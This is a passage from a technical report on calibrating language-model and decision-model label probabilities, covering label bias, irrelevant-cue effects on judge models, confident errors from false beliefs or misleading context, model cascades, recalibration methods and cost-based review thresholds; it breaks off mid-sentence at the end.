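To get $\bar p(y)$, the probability of label $y$ is averaged separately over the items with each correct label, and then those averages are averaged. This keeps an uneven mix of labels in the test set from being mistaken for model bias. For example, suppose a test set has 90 true claims and 10 false ones, and a model gives every correct label a probability of 1. Its plain average for "true" is 0.90, but its averages within the two groups are 1 and 0, so $\bar p(\text{true})$ is 0.50 and the bias score is 0.

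The second measure is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of the accuracies for the individual labels, where $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{y \in L}(\text{acc}_y - \text{acc})^2}$$

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every item has a bias score of only 0.05. But if half the items are "yes" and half are "no", it gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, so its RSD is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Conversely, a model can be equally accurate on both labels, with an RSD of 0, and still favour one in its probabilities. That preference may cause errors on harder items.

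Every Llama 2 model had an RSD of at least 0.6 with two or fewer worked examples, and the RSD was still about 0.4 with eight. Instruction tuning lowered the RSD, meaning the models were accurate on more of the labels, but it often raised the bias score, meaning their average probabilities moved further from an even split. The rise in the bias score matters as much as the drop in RSD to anyone who reads the probabilities as confidence.

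Contextual calibration made the bias of tuned models substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped in many settings but mostly failed on tuned models with eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that the placeholders and random words these methods use are too unlike the clean inputs used in instruction tuning. Their method instead uses the worked examples already in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, has the model label it with the others still in place, averages the probabilities within each correct label, and uses the averages to correct predictions on new items. With 8 or 16 examples, it reduced bias and improved accuracy more than the other two methods, but RSD remained considerable.

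### A correction for changing examples

Some programs choose different worked examples for each item, such as those most similar to it. The model's preference for a label then changes from item to item, and measuring it each time requires several extra requests. Surprise calibration, a method from Tan and colleagues, estimates the preference from the examples themselves.

As the model processes the prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible label of an example before it reaches the actual label. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the actual label's probability. A label given a probability of 0.90 has a surprise of 0.11, and one given 0.10 has a surprise of 2.30. In four two-label tasks, more surprising examples moved the model's preference further towards their own label. The model's preference also generally shifted away from recent labels, so the two effects could partly cancel.

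A small additional network reads the sequence of surprises and predicts how much to adjust each label. On eight datasets, with three examples per prompt, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74.1% | 72.8% | 76.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 81.0% |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy on six of the eight datasets, even though it measured the preference separately for each item. The comparison somewhat favours surprise calibration, because its network trains on labelled items, which the other two methods don't need. A user with enough labelled items to train the network could also measure the accuracy for each label directly.

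### Irrelevant cues in decision models

An irrelevant detail in the input can also change a score. This is not label bias in the strict sense, because the effect depends on the item, so subtracting a constant does not remove it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested the effect of such details on eight decision models, including Jev, and on seven language models that write their verdicts. Each model had to decide which of two answers, A or B, was better.

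The researchers made 13,251 altered prompts. Some swapped the two answers, and others added a made-up citation, rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, or claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. They also sent each original prompt twice to subtract the verdict changes that happen by chance. A model counted as biased in a test if a cue clearly produced the wrong reaction in more than 5 of every 100 prompts beyond chance.

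Every decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. An emotional tone and the order of the answers affected all eight. The instruction to ignore the order did not prevent this. The table shows four tests in which the decision models differed from the five language models of 2026:

| Cue | Biased decision models, out of 8 | Biased language models, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers change places | 8 | 0 |
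| A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| A famous model's name on the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 3 | 5 |

Specialised training may have added some of these biases. Beyond the number expected by chance, the claim about what most people prefer changed 6 verdicts in 100 in the language model Qwen3.8-27B, 26 in Perplexity Decider and 27 in Clef. The last two are decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. The experiment can't show whether the training caused the difference, because the decision models also return their verdicts in a different form and without an explanation.

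In most tests, verdicts with low confidence were more likely to flip. Verdicts with an original probability below 0.6 flipped 30 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. A shift in the log odds would produce this pattern. A shift of 1, for example, would flip a verdict at 0.60 but not one at 0.90.

Two tests do not fit this pattern, and Lukassen and colleagues left them out of these percentages. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, or adding a citation to it, could flip even confident verdicts. The emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99 to 42 percent. Some of these flips may be justified, however. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, and the citations were invented, so a model could be right to mark down answers that include them.

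In the tests on tone, citations, order and majority opinion, the typical decision model's probability also moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 percent of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Repeating a prompt unchanged moved the probability by only 0.003. In the log-odds example, the shift of 1 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.77 but leaves the verdict the same. A program that accepts verdicts above 0.85 would no longer accept this one, even though the change to the prompt was irrelevant.

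On questions from real users, ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 across the decision models, and the better calibrated ones were not less biased. A second model may not catch the errors, because prompts that flipped the decision models' answers also tended to flip those of language models from 2026. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities reliably corrects for the effect of answer order. This doubles the number of queries, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

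## High scores on false beliefs and misleading inputs

Correcting for label bias removes only the part of a score that is the same for every item. A model may also have learned something false about one item. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and a model trained on their writing might give that statement a probability of 0.97 for "true". Scoring an empty input would not reveal this error, because it is in $s(x)$, the part of the log odds that depends on the statement. A false passage in the prompt can also produce a high score for a false statement.

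### Why no threshold catches a firmly held error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. In 70 of the 100 errors, the model is uncertain, and most of these errors have low scores. The other 30 come from false beliefs, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the right answers.

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Hesitant errors accepted | False beliefs accepted | Error rate |
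|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 900 | 70 | 30 | 10.0% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 7 | 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0 | 10 | 3.2% |
| 0.999 | 90 | 0 | 3 | 3.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 rejects 210 right answers and seven wrong ones, but the error rate stays at 3.2 percent. That is the share of false beliefs among all answers that are not hesitant errors (30 of 930), and no threshold brings the error rate lower.

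The error AUROC can be high despite this floor. If all 70 hesitant errors scored below every right answer and the other 30 errors ranked at chance, it would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, about the level that Plaut and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo. Recalibration doesn't help, because a right and a wrong answer with the same score still have the same score afterwards.

### Misconceptions and stereotypes from the training text

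If 90 percent of the passages that answer a question repeat a misconception, pretraining pushes the misconception's probability towards 0.90. The model is then calibrated to what people write, but its most likely answer is false. Post-training may correct the error, but polarization can push the probability closer to 1.

It is unclear how often false beliefs get high scores. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, which suggests that models are not always overconfident in misconceptions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked 100 claims in biographies written by models. The average stated confidence was 0.919 for the 83 supported claims and 0.830 for the five false ones, but one of the false claims scored at least 0.90. Five false claims are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

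A belief can also become false after training. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. It answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained. The first token, "Joe", had a probability of about 0.98, based on the five highest logits they list.

Stereotypes cause a related problem when a model applies a fact about a group to a particular person. Suppose a model labels the sex of nurses from texts that don't mention it, and always answers "woman" with a confidence of 0.90. If 90 percent of the nurses are women, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about every man. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* that calibration measures don't detect such differences in error rate between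 items with the same confidence, known as grouping loss.

Post-training may make this worse. A model as polarized as the instruction-tuned ones in Cruz and colleagues' census experiment would give "woman" a score of 0.99 and misclassify every man.

### False statements in the prompt

Programs often add retrieved documents to the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. To test what happens when a document is wrong, Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and the Arabic-specialised Fanar 9B answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

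The share of right answers was most often close to 1 with the correct passage and close to 0 with the false one, so the models consistently made the same kind of mistake when given the false passage. Uncertainty stayed low on questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one.

The uncertainty score in this experiment is not a label probability. It uses the $K$ highest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$:

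$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

In the question about the president, the five logits without a passage sum to 107.15, which gives an uncertainty of 5/(107.15 + 5) = 0.045. When the prompt falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model answers in line with this claim, and the uncertainty falls to 0.033. Adding 10 to every logit would also lower the uncertainty but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, so low uncertainty doesn't prove that a label probability would be high. It would be high in this example because the top logit exceeds the next by 13.2, which puts its probability above 0.9999.

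A model that follows a false passage gives the correct label if the question is whether the passage supports a claim. If the user wants to know whether the claim is true, the same label is wrong, even though the model assigns it a high probability.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models which knew a fact were more confident and more likely to resist a false statement about it. It recommends extra scrutiny when a model accepts such a statement with high confidence. However, the models stated their confidence as a number, and Gemini gave the highest value in 91 percent of cases, so its scores varied too little to be much use for ranking answers.

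### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such errors in three steps:

1. They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly again and again, both when it took the most probable tokens and when it sampled at random.
2. They put a short text before each question and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test.
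3. They counted an error as confident if the probability of the answer's first token was above a threshold.

The certainty threshold was chosen to minimize the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Across models and ways of measuring certainty, 10 to 40 percent of the errors were still above the threshold. For the pretrained Mistral 7B, the threshold was only 0.5, which few users would call certain, but about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B did no better than the 9-billion-parameter version.

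The confident errors made with the two texts overlapped more than chance would predict. For the tuned Mistral model on one set of questions, 36 percent of the confident errors found with either text occurred with both, compared with 8 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

The Alice and Bob text contains spelling mistakes, and in it most students score at most 75 percent and Bob only needs to pass. A model that answers wrongly may therefore be imitating a mediocre student. The child's request has no such hints and still led to confident errors, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

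In the follow-up paper *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the models had the correct information. They changed the models' internal activations in a way meant to bring out correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22 percent on facts the models had seemed to know, and by less than 8 percent on other facts. Models also differed in which known facts they got wrong, which suggests that a second model could catch some of these errors.

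*When to Trust Context* (2025) reports a more favourable result for high scores. In tests of models such as GPT-4o, more than 95 percent of the answers with a self-confidence of at least 0.95 concerned facts that the model knew well, as measured by repeated sampling. The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. In the invented example above, 27 percent of the errors pass a threshold of 0.90, but they make up only 4.3 percent of the accepted answers.

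### When the right answer or the evidence is missing

Label probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this situation with its questions about court citations. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar legal rule, or holding, from another case replaced the correct one. Every question had a sixth option saying that none of the listed holdings was right.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
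|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The first four are decision models, and the last two write text. Jev picked the fewest wrong holdings, partly because it chose "none" so often that it also rejected a quarter of the correct ones. Perplexity's pplx-decider chose "none" too rarely, although its probability for "none" separated the two kinds of question better than Jev's did (AUROC 0.887 compared with 0.784). Much of its failure therefore comes from a bias against "none", which a lower threshold for that label could partly correct.

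*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* made a harsher change to 2,382 medical questions by replacing the correct answer with "none of the above". Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models. Jev 1.14 dropped from 77.7 to 66.3 percent, and it missed the change on 29 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When the correct answer stayed on the list and "abstain" was added as an option, Jev abstained only 4.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was just 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on all the questions.

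In 1,819 of the study's full set of 8,742 medical decisions, Jev 1.13 gave its chosen answer a probability of 1, and 102 of those answers were wrong. Calibrated scores would have led to only about nine errors, even if every 1 had been rounded up from 0.995. When the researchers scored each option with a separate yes-or-no question instead, no answer got a score of 1. The most confident 5 percent of answers were then right more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 94 to 95 percent before. The same change made another decision model, D3-27B, worse at ranking its answers.

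Sometimes the right label is on the list, but the evidence for it is missing, for example because a program cut off a long document. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) replaced the decisive text with neutral filler. With 800 tokens of filler, average confidence was 0.57 for the released version of a decision model and 0.67 and 0.83 for two versions with further training, which were almost as confident as when the evidence was present. On a sentiment question with three labels, the released version gave the same answer to 90.7 percent of these documents, so label bias determines the answer when the text provides no evidence. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites an audit by Shankaranarayana and colleagues, in which Jev's confidence could stay high without any relevant information.

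Stated confidence can also change much less than accuracy does. In *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an AI agent's accuracy on life-science tasks varied by 63 percentage points across ten conditions, while its average confidence varied by 12 points. Accuracy rose from 78.3 to 83.6 percent when the researchers removed a file of evidence from the prompt, but this also changed the prompt's length and format, so the loss of evidence may not explain the increase.

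### Decision models as hallucination checkers

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, provide the most direct test of whether label probabilities expose a checker's own mistakes. They combined six datasets into 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. Five decision models and GPT-6 Sol, which writes text, had to say whether each response contained one particular type of error. The table gives balanced accuracy:

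| Type of error | Items | Items with the error | Jev | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 1,621 | 344 | 75.0% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invented or unverifiable | 1,616 | 339 | 80.7% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Not supported by the source | 2,675 | 943 | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | 538 | 69.0% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 2,294 | 1,600 | 61.8% | 71.1% | 78.9% |

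Perplexity's model was the best decision model on every type except invented facts, where GPT-6 Luna led. Models with equal scores could make opposite mistakes. On claims that the source doesn't support, Perplexity's model missed 31.5 percent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the sound responses, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 percent and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent.

All the decision models were overconfident on average. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12 for Jev, Perplexity's model, Cloudflare's Clef and Liquid AI's d1, and by 0.18 for GPT-6 Luna. The dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in this gap and the choice of model only 15 percent, so a model that is well calibrated on one kind of error may not be on another.

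The error AUROC of the decision models ranged from 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.73 for Clef and Perplexity's model. By type of error, it was lowest for broken instructions, at 0.64, and highest for invented facts, at 0.75. Confidence always carried some information, but many errors had high scores:

| Model | Share of all decisions at 0.9 or higher | Share of errors at 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Clef | 25% | 10% |
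| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol, stated estimates | 88% | 69% |

Each of the other three decision models also gave scores of 0.9 or higher to between 10 and 30 percent of its errors. Clef's figure is low partly because it rarely gives such scores to any answer. GPT-6 Sol's figure is not directly comparable because it is based on probabilities the model wrote down, while the decision models returned label probabilities.

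Not all of these confident errors are false beliefs. GPT-6 Luna flagged as "hallucinated" 70 percent of the responses that the source supported and 89 percent of those that followed their instructions, which looks like a strong bias toward that label. Liu and colleagues did not correct for label bias, and doing so might remove some of these errors.

Other errors depended on the evidence in the item. Perplexity's model caught 91 percent of the contradictions created by adding text to a document, but only 32 percent of those created by replacing a single sentence. It also caught 71 percent of the unsupported claims that annotators considered evident, but only 42 percent of the subtle ones. A text with a subtle error looks mostly like a sound text, so it is understandable that a model would confidently label it "no hallucination".

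### Passing uncertain items to other models

Liu and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the strongest decision model for each type of error passes the items it is least confident about to a second model, which can pass some on to a third. They tried 36 combinations of how many items to pass on. The best combinations raised balanced accuracy by 3.3 points on factual contradictions, 1.9 on invented facts and 2.0 on unsupported claims. With these gains, the cascade scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than GPT-6 Sol at 1 to 3 percent of the cost.

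Choosing the best of 36 combinations on the same items used to score them inflates the best one's score. When the researchers chose the combination on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, the gains over the strongest single decision model remained, but the lead over GPT-6 Sol was no longer statistically significant. On self-contradictions, the best cascade never passed an item to another model. On broken instructions, it gained at most 0.7 points, which could be chance. A cascade also can't correct the first model's confident errors, because the first model doesn't pass those items on.

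### A task on which every language model fails

Jev failed more completely on Ibrahim and Zaki's empathy task. It gave 78 percent of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but its accuracy on them was only about one percentage point above the task's base rate of 37.1 percent, so high confidence carried almost no information. Jev's accuracy at this confidence level varied widely on other tasks. It was 97.5 percent for figures of speech and 61.1 percent for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

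Asking another language model would not have exposed the empathy errors. The 19 language models in the comparison had macro-F1 scores between 20.6 and 31.4, below the 33.3 of random guessing. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model trained on labelled examples of the task, scored 71.6 in an earlier study. The language models may have applied a different definition of empathy from the annotators', in which case the errors come from the label definition rather than a false belief. A high score doesn't show which explanation is right, and a second language model with the same definition of empathy would confirm the wrong labels.

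### Outside evidence

A trustworthy document is the most direct remedy for a false belief, as the large effect of correct passages in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests. But the models in that experiment followed false passages too. Evidence helps only if its errors are independent of the model's. A web page that repeats a popular misconception may come from the same body of writing the model learned it from. An official register or a calculation is less likely to share the mistake.

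Comparing the scores with and without the document can reveal a conflict between the model's memory and the document. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gets 0.97 from memory and 0.04 with an encyclopedia entry in the prompt, a person can check which is right. If the score stays at 0.97, the model may not have used the entry. Adding the document also doesn't help when the model fails to detect that it contradicts the statement, as with the subtle contradictions.

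### Differently trained models

A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, and the overlap varied greatly in Liu and colleagues' study. Based on the published error rates, Perplexity's model was wrong on about 13 percent of the items on unsupported claims, and GPT-6 Sol on about 21 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 2.7 percent of the items. Both were wrong on 4 percent, so GPT-6 Sol was also wrong on about three in ten of the items that Perplexity's model got wrong.

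On self-contradictions, the two models' error rates were about 20 and 18 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 3.6 percent of the items. Both were actually wrong on 11 to 13 percent, so GPT-6 Sol repeated roughly three fifths of the errors Perplexity's model made. Agreement between models is therefore weakest as evidence on the kinds of error they find hardest.

Disagreement between models is still useful. *Commit or Abstain?* accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other items to a person. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but raised unnecessary human reviews from 3.0 to 12.7 percent of items. Both models agreed on the remaining errors. In one of the paper's examples, six language models from five companies chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models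 correctly chose "none". Differences in training or format may matter more than which company made the model.

A model trained on labelled examples of the task differs more from general language models, as the empathy results show. It can learn from the labels a definition that is not in the prompt, as well as the annotators' mistakes.

### Labelled checks by subgroup

Checking a random sample of high-scoring labels by hand doesn't depend on any model's confidence, so it can catch errors that all the models share. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend labelling a small set of examples for every concept before trusting a threshold. They expected Jev to be worse calibrated on Indian English dialect than on similar tasks, but it was better calibrated, so intuition doesn't reliably predict where the errors will be.

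A single sample of the whole collection can miss errors concentrated in a subgroup. Suppose 5 percent of the high-scoring labels in a subgroup are wrong. A sample of 59 from that subgroup has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these errors. If the subgroup makes up only 2 percent of the collection, a sample of 300 from the whole collection has only about a 26 percent chance of including one. Drawing a separate sample for each topic, language or group of people for which an error would matter is therefore better. In the nurse example, checking the labels for men would expose the problem.

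People who check labels should use a source rather than memory, because they may share the model's false belief, especially if it is a common misconception. Reference labels can also be wrong, which makes a confident correct answer look like a confident error until someone checks the reference. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes a trivia question about how many Grand Slam titles the tennis player Jimmy Connors won. The reference answer was ten, but the model correctly answered eight. Fixing such reference errors, and accepting correct answers that had been marked wrong for their wording, raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet.

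## Correcting the scores and choosing when to trust a label

The hand-checked labels used to find confident errors can also be used to correct the scores. A user runs the model on items with known labels, checks whether the model labeled each one correctly, and fits a formula that turns a raw score into the accuracy seen at that score. This doesn't change the model. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, calls such a formula a calibration map.

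Some businesses already have the labels. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, gives the example of a support application that records which team resolved each ticket. Levin advises first checking that the stored answer is correct and that it answers the same question the model gets. The team that resolved a ticket may not be the team that should have received it.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic

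Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the label probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them less even. The user picks the $T$ that minimizes the average negative log probability of the correct labels in the sample. If a service returns probabilities but no logits, the logarithms of those probabilities work equally well.

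Since the temperature is the only number to estimate, a small sample can be enough. In Islam's test on banking messages, Jev's average confidence was 88.1 percent and its accuracy was 79.5 percent. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages lowered the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labelled messages lowered it only slightly further, to 0.058.

Because of rounding, Jev gave 41 percent of those messages a confidence of exactly 1.0. Temperature scaling can't change these scores because the other labels have a probability of zero, so a program has to replace the zeros with a small number first. On a two-label question, for example, treating 1.0 as 0.995 and using a temperature of 1.4 gives 0.978.

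Platt scaling adds a second number. For two labels, where $p$ is the raw probability of "true" and $q$ the corrected one,

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The slope $a$ is the inverse of the temperature ($a = 1/T$), and the intercept $b$ shifts every item's score towards the same label. Estimating $b$ requires enough examples of both labels. If 5 percent of texts contain a hallucination, a random sample of 50 will include about two or three of them, which is too few.

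*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) applied Platt scaling to Jev's answers about police reports of Texas car crashes. Islam reports a slope of 1.63, which means Jev was underconfident there. With no intercept, this slope raises a score from 0.80 to 0.91. Either Platt scaling or isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. It sorts the sample by score and starts with each item's own result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Take ten answers in order of score:

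| Score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The result is a staircase that can follow any rising curve, including one that is accurate at the top and overconfident in the middle, as Jev's was on the banking messages. But a small sample can make the steps unreliable. In the example, two right answers were enough to turn 0.97 into certainty. If a step should be 0.70 and rests on 25 items, its standard error is 0.09. Reducing that to about 0.05 on each of ten steps takes around 1,000 labeled items. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) applies the same procedure to the share of repeated samples in which a model gives the same answer, so it doesn't need label probabilities.

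Whichever method a user chooses, the test of the correction needs items that played no part in fitting it.

### What one temperature leaves unchanged

With two labels, the log odds of "true" are $s(x) + b$, where $s(x)$ comes from the item and $b$ is the model's bias toward that label. Temperature scaling divides this sum by $T$, giving $(s(x)+b)/T$. The sign stays the same, so no label changes. If an empty input gives "true" a probability of 0.80, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. Higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.50 but never all the way.

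The order of the items doesn't change either, so a program that sends the 100 least certain items to a person will send the same 100.

Platt scaling can do both. Suppose the model prefers "true" at 4 to 1 and is also overconfident, so that the right correction has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.69:

| Raw probability of "true" | Temperature of 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
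| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The items with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for "true" start with equal confidence, and temperature scaling keeps them equal. Platt scaling changes the first to a doubtful "false" and makes the second a fairly confident "false". This works only if the user fits the probability of "true" against the correct label. If the user instead fits the model's confidence against whether it was right, the correction treats both labels alike and doesn't remove the model's preference for "true".

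With three or more labels, applying a temperature can change how items rank by the probability of their top label. Suppose one item has label probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the top probability falls to 0.45 for the first item but only to 0.53 for the second, because the first has two other labels that gain probability and the second has one.

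Islam describes a fair-die test that shows that temperature scaling is a poor correction for a model's preference for one label. Jev predicted face 1 in all 400 trials, with an average probability of 82.9 percent, and was right 19 percent of the time. If the remaining probability was spread evenly over the other faces, lowering the score to 0.19 requires a temperature of about 20. The same temperature would lower a well-founded 0.99 on a true-or-false question to 0.56.

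### One model, several temperatures

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested three decision models on classifying social media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE from 0.088–0.098 to 0.037–0.047. The temperatures averaged about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI's decision model. The average was 0.8 for Strands Decider 2B, a small model that runs on the user's own hardware, so its scores had been slightly too low.

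Temperature scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted on labels from the dataset being classified. Piccolo and colleagues also trained small classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, where their ECE was about 0.2. Fitting the temperature on labels from the new dataset lowered the ECE to 0.059, while fitting it on labels from the original dataset lowered it only to between 0.10 and 0.12.

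In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences within a single model, Jev, which they used to judge other models' answers. The best temperature was 0.65 for ordinary comparisons of two replies, 2.15 for comparisons that need reasoning, and 4.45 for judging whether evidence supports an answer. On new items, the correction greatly improved the probabilities for the evidence task but made them slightly worse for the two comparison tasks. The temperatures for the comparison tasks came from only 64 and 32 labelled pairs, so 50 labels, which were enough for Islam, may not be enough elsewhere.

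### Fine-tuning and recalibrating with few labels

A user with labelled items could also train the model on them. Xie and colleagues got well calibrated scores this way, with 5,000 examples per task. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, tried it with far fewer. They used an instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen with 7 billion, on five tasks with 2 to 77 labels. The number of examples ranged from 32 for the smallest tasks to 2,464 for the largest.

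They measured the quality of the probabilities by the average negative log probability of the correct label, divided by the same average for a program that always returns the overall frequency of each label. A value above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than those frequencies. The untrained Llama chose labels better than chance, but its value was above 1 on most of the tasks.

Fine-tuning improved the choice of label more than recalibration did at every sample size, but it also made the model overconfident because it had partly memorised a small sample. Stopping the training early or using softer targets improved the probabilities but sometimes made the labels slightly worse. When examples were scarcest, recalibration without fine-tuning could give better probabilities than fine-tuning. Adjusting only a temperature was often ineffective. Adding an intercept for each label worked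 much better, as one would expect if the model was biased towards some labels.

Doing both raises a problem of how to share out the examples. A fine-tuned model looks well calibrated on the examples it trained on, so a correction fitted on them changes almost nothing. Setting some aside for the correction leaves fewer for the training. Estienne and colleagues get around this by training twice:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70 percent of the examples.
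2. Score the other 30 percent with it and fit the correction on those scores.
3. Discard that model and fine-tune a new one on all the examples.
4. Apply the correction from step 2 to the new model's scores.

The combination matched or beat the better of the two single methods on both labels and probabilities. It also brought the small Llama close to the Qwen model, which is seven times its size. The procedure relies on the second model being about as overconfident as the first, even though the second was trained on more examples. The results suggest that this was close enough to true on these five tasks. The procedure requires a second round of training and a model whose weights the user can change.

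### When a review is worth its cost

Once the scores are calibrated, the threshold for deferral follows from two costs. Let $w$ be the cost of a wrong label, $r$ the cost of a review by a person, and $c$ the chance that the label is right. Accepting the label costs $w(1-c)$ on average, and a review costs $r$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$w(1-c) < r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > 1 - \frac{r}{w}$$

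If a wrong label carries a loss of 10 and a review a loss of 1, accepting a label is better than reviewing it when its probability of being correct is above 0.9. The expected loss from accepting is 0.5 at a probability of 0.95 and 2 at 0.80. This rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Parikh (2026) applies it to decision models in *To Make, or to Buy*.

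The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 3 percent of items wrong, a review costs 1.3 once their errors are included, and the threshold falls to 0.87. The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If passing an unsupported claim costs 10 and rejecting a supported one costs 2, the program should answer "supported" when the probability of "supported" is above 0.9, answer "unsupported" when that probability is below 0.5, and send everything in between to a person.

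Overconfident scores make the rule accept too much. The table shows a two-label model whose scores need a temperature of 2, with the same costs of 10 and 1:

| Score | Real chance of being right | Average cost of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

A program that treats the scores as accurate probabilities accepts every label that scores above 0.9, but accepting a label has a lower expected loss than reviewing it only when the score is above 0.988. For 100 items that score 0.95, the expected loss is 187 from accepting the labels and 100 from reviewing them. Underconfident scores instead lead people to review labels that were safe to accept.

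### Accepted share and error rate

Many users can't put a price on an error and prefer to set a target, such as 95 percent right among the labels they accept. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also the share of items accepted. The results that Li and colleagues report for Jev on 4,850 judgments show how the two move together:

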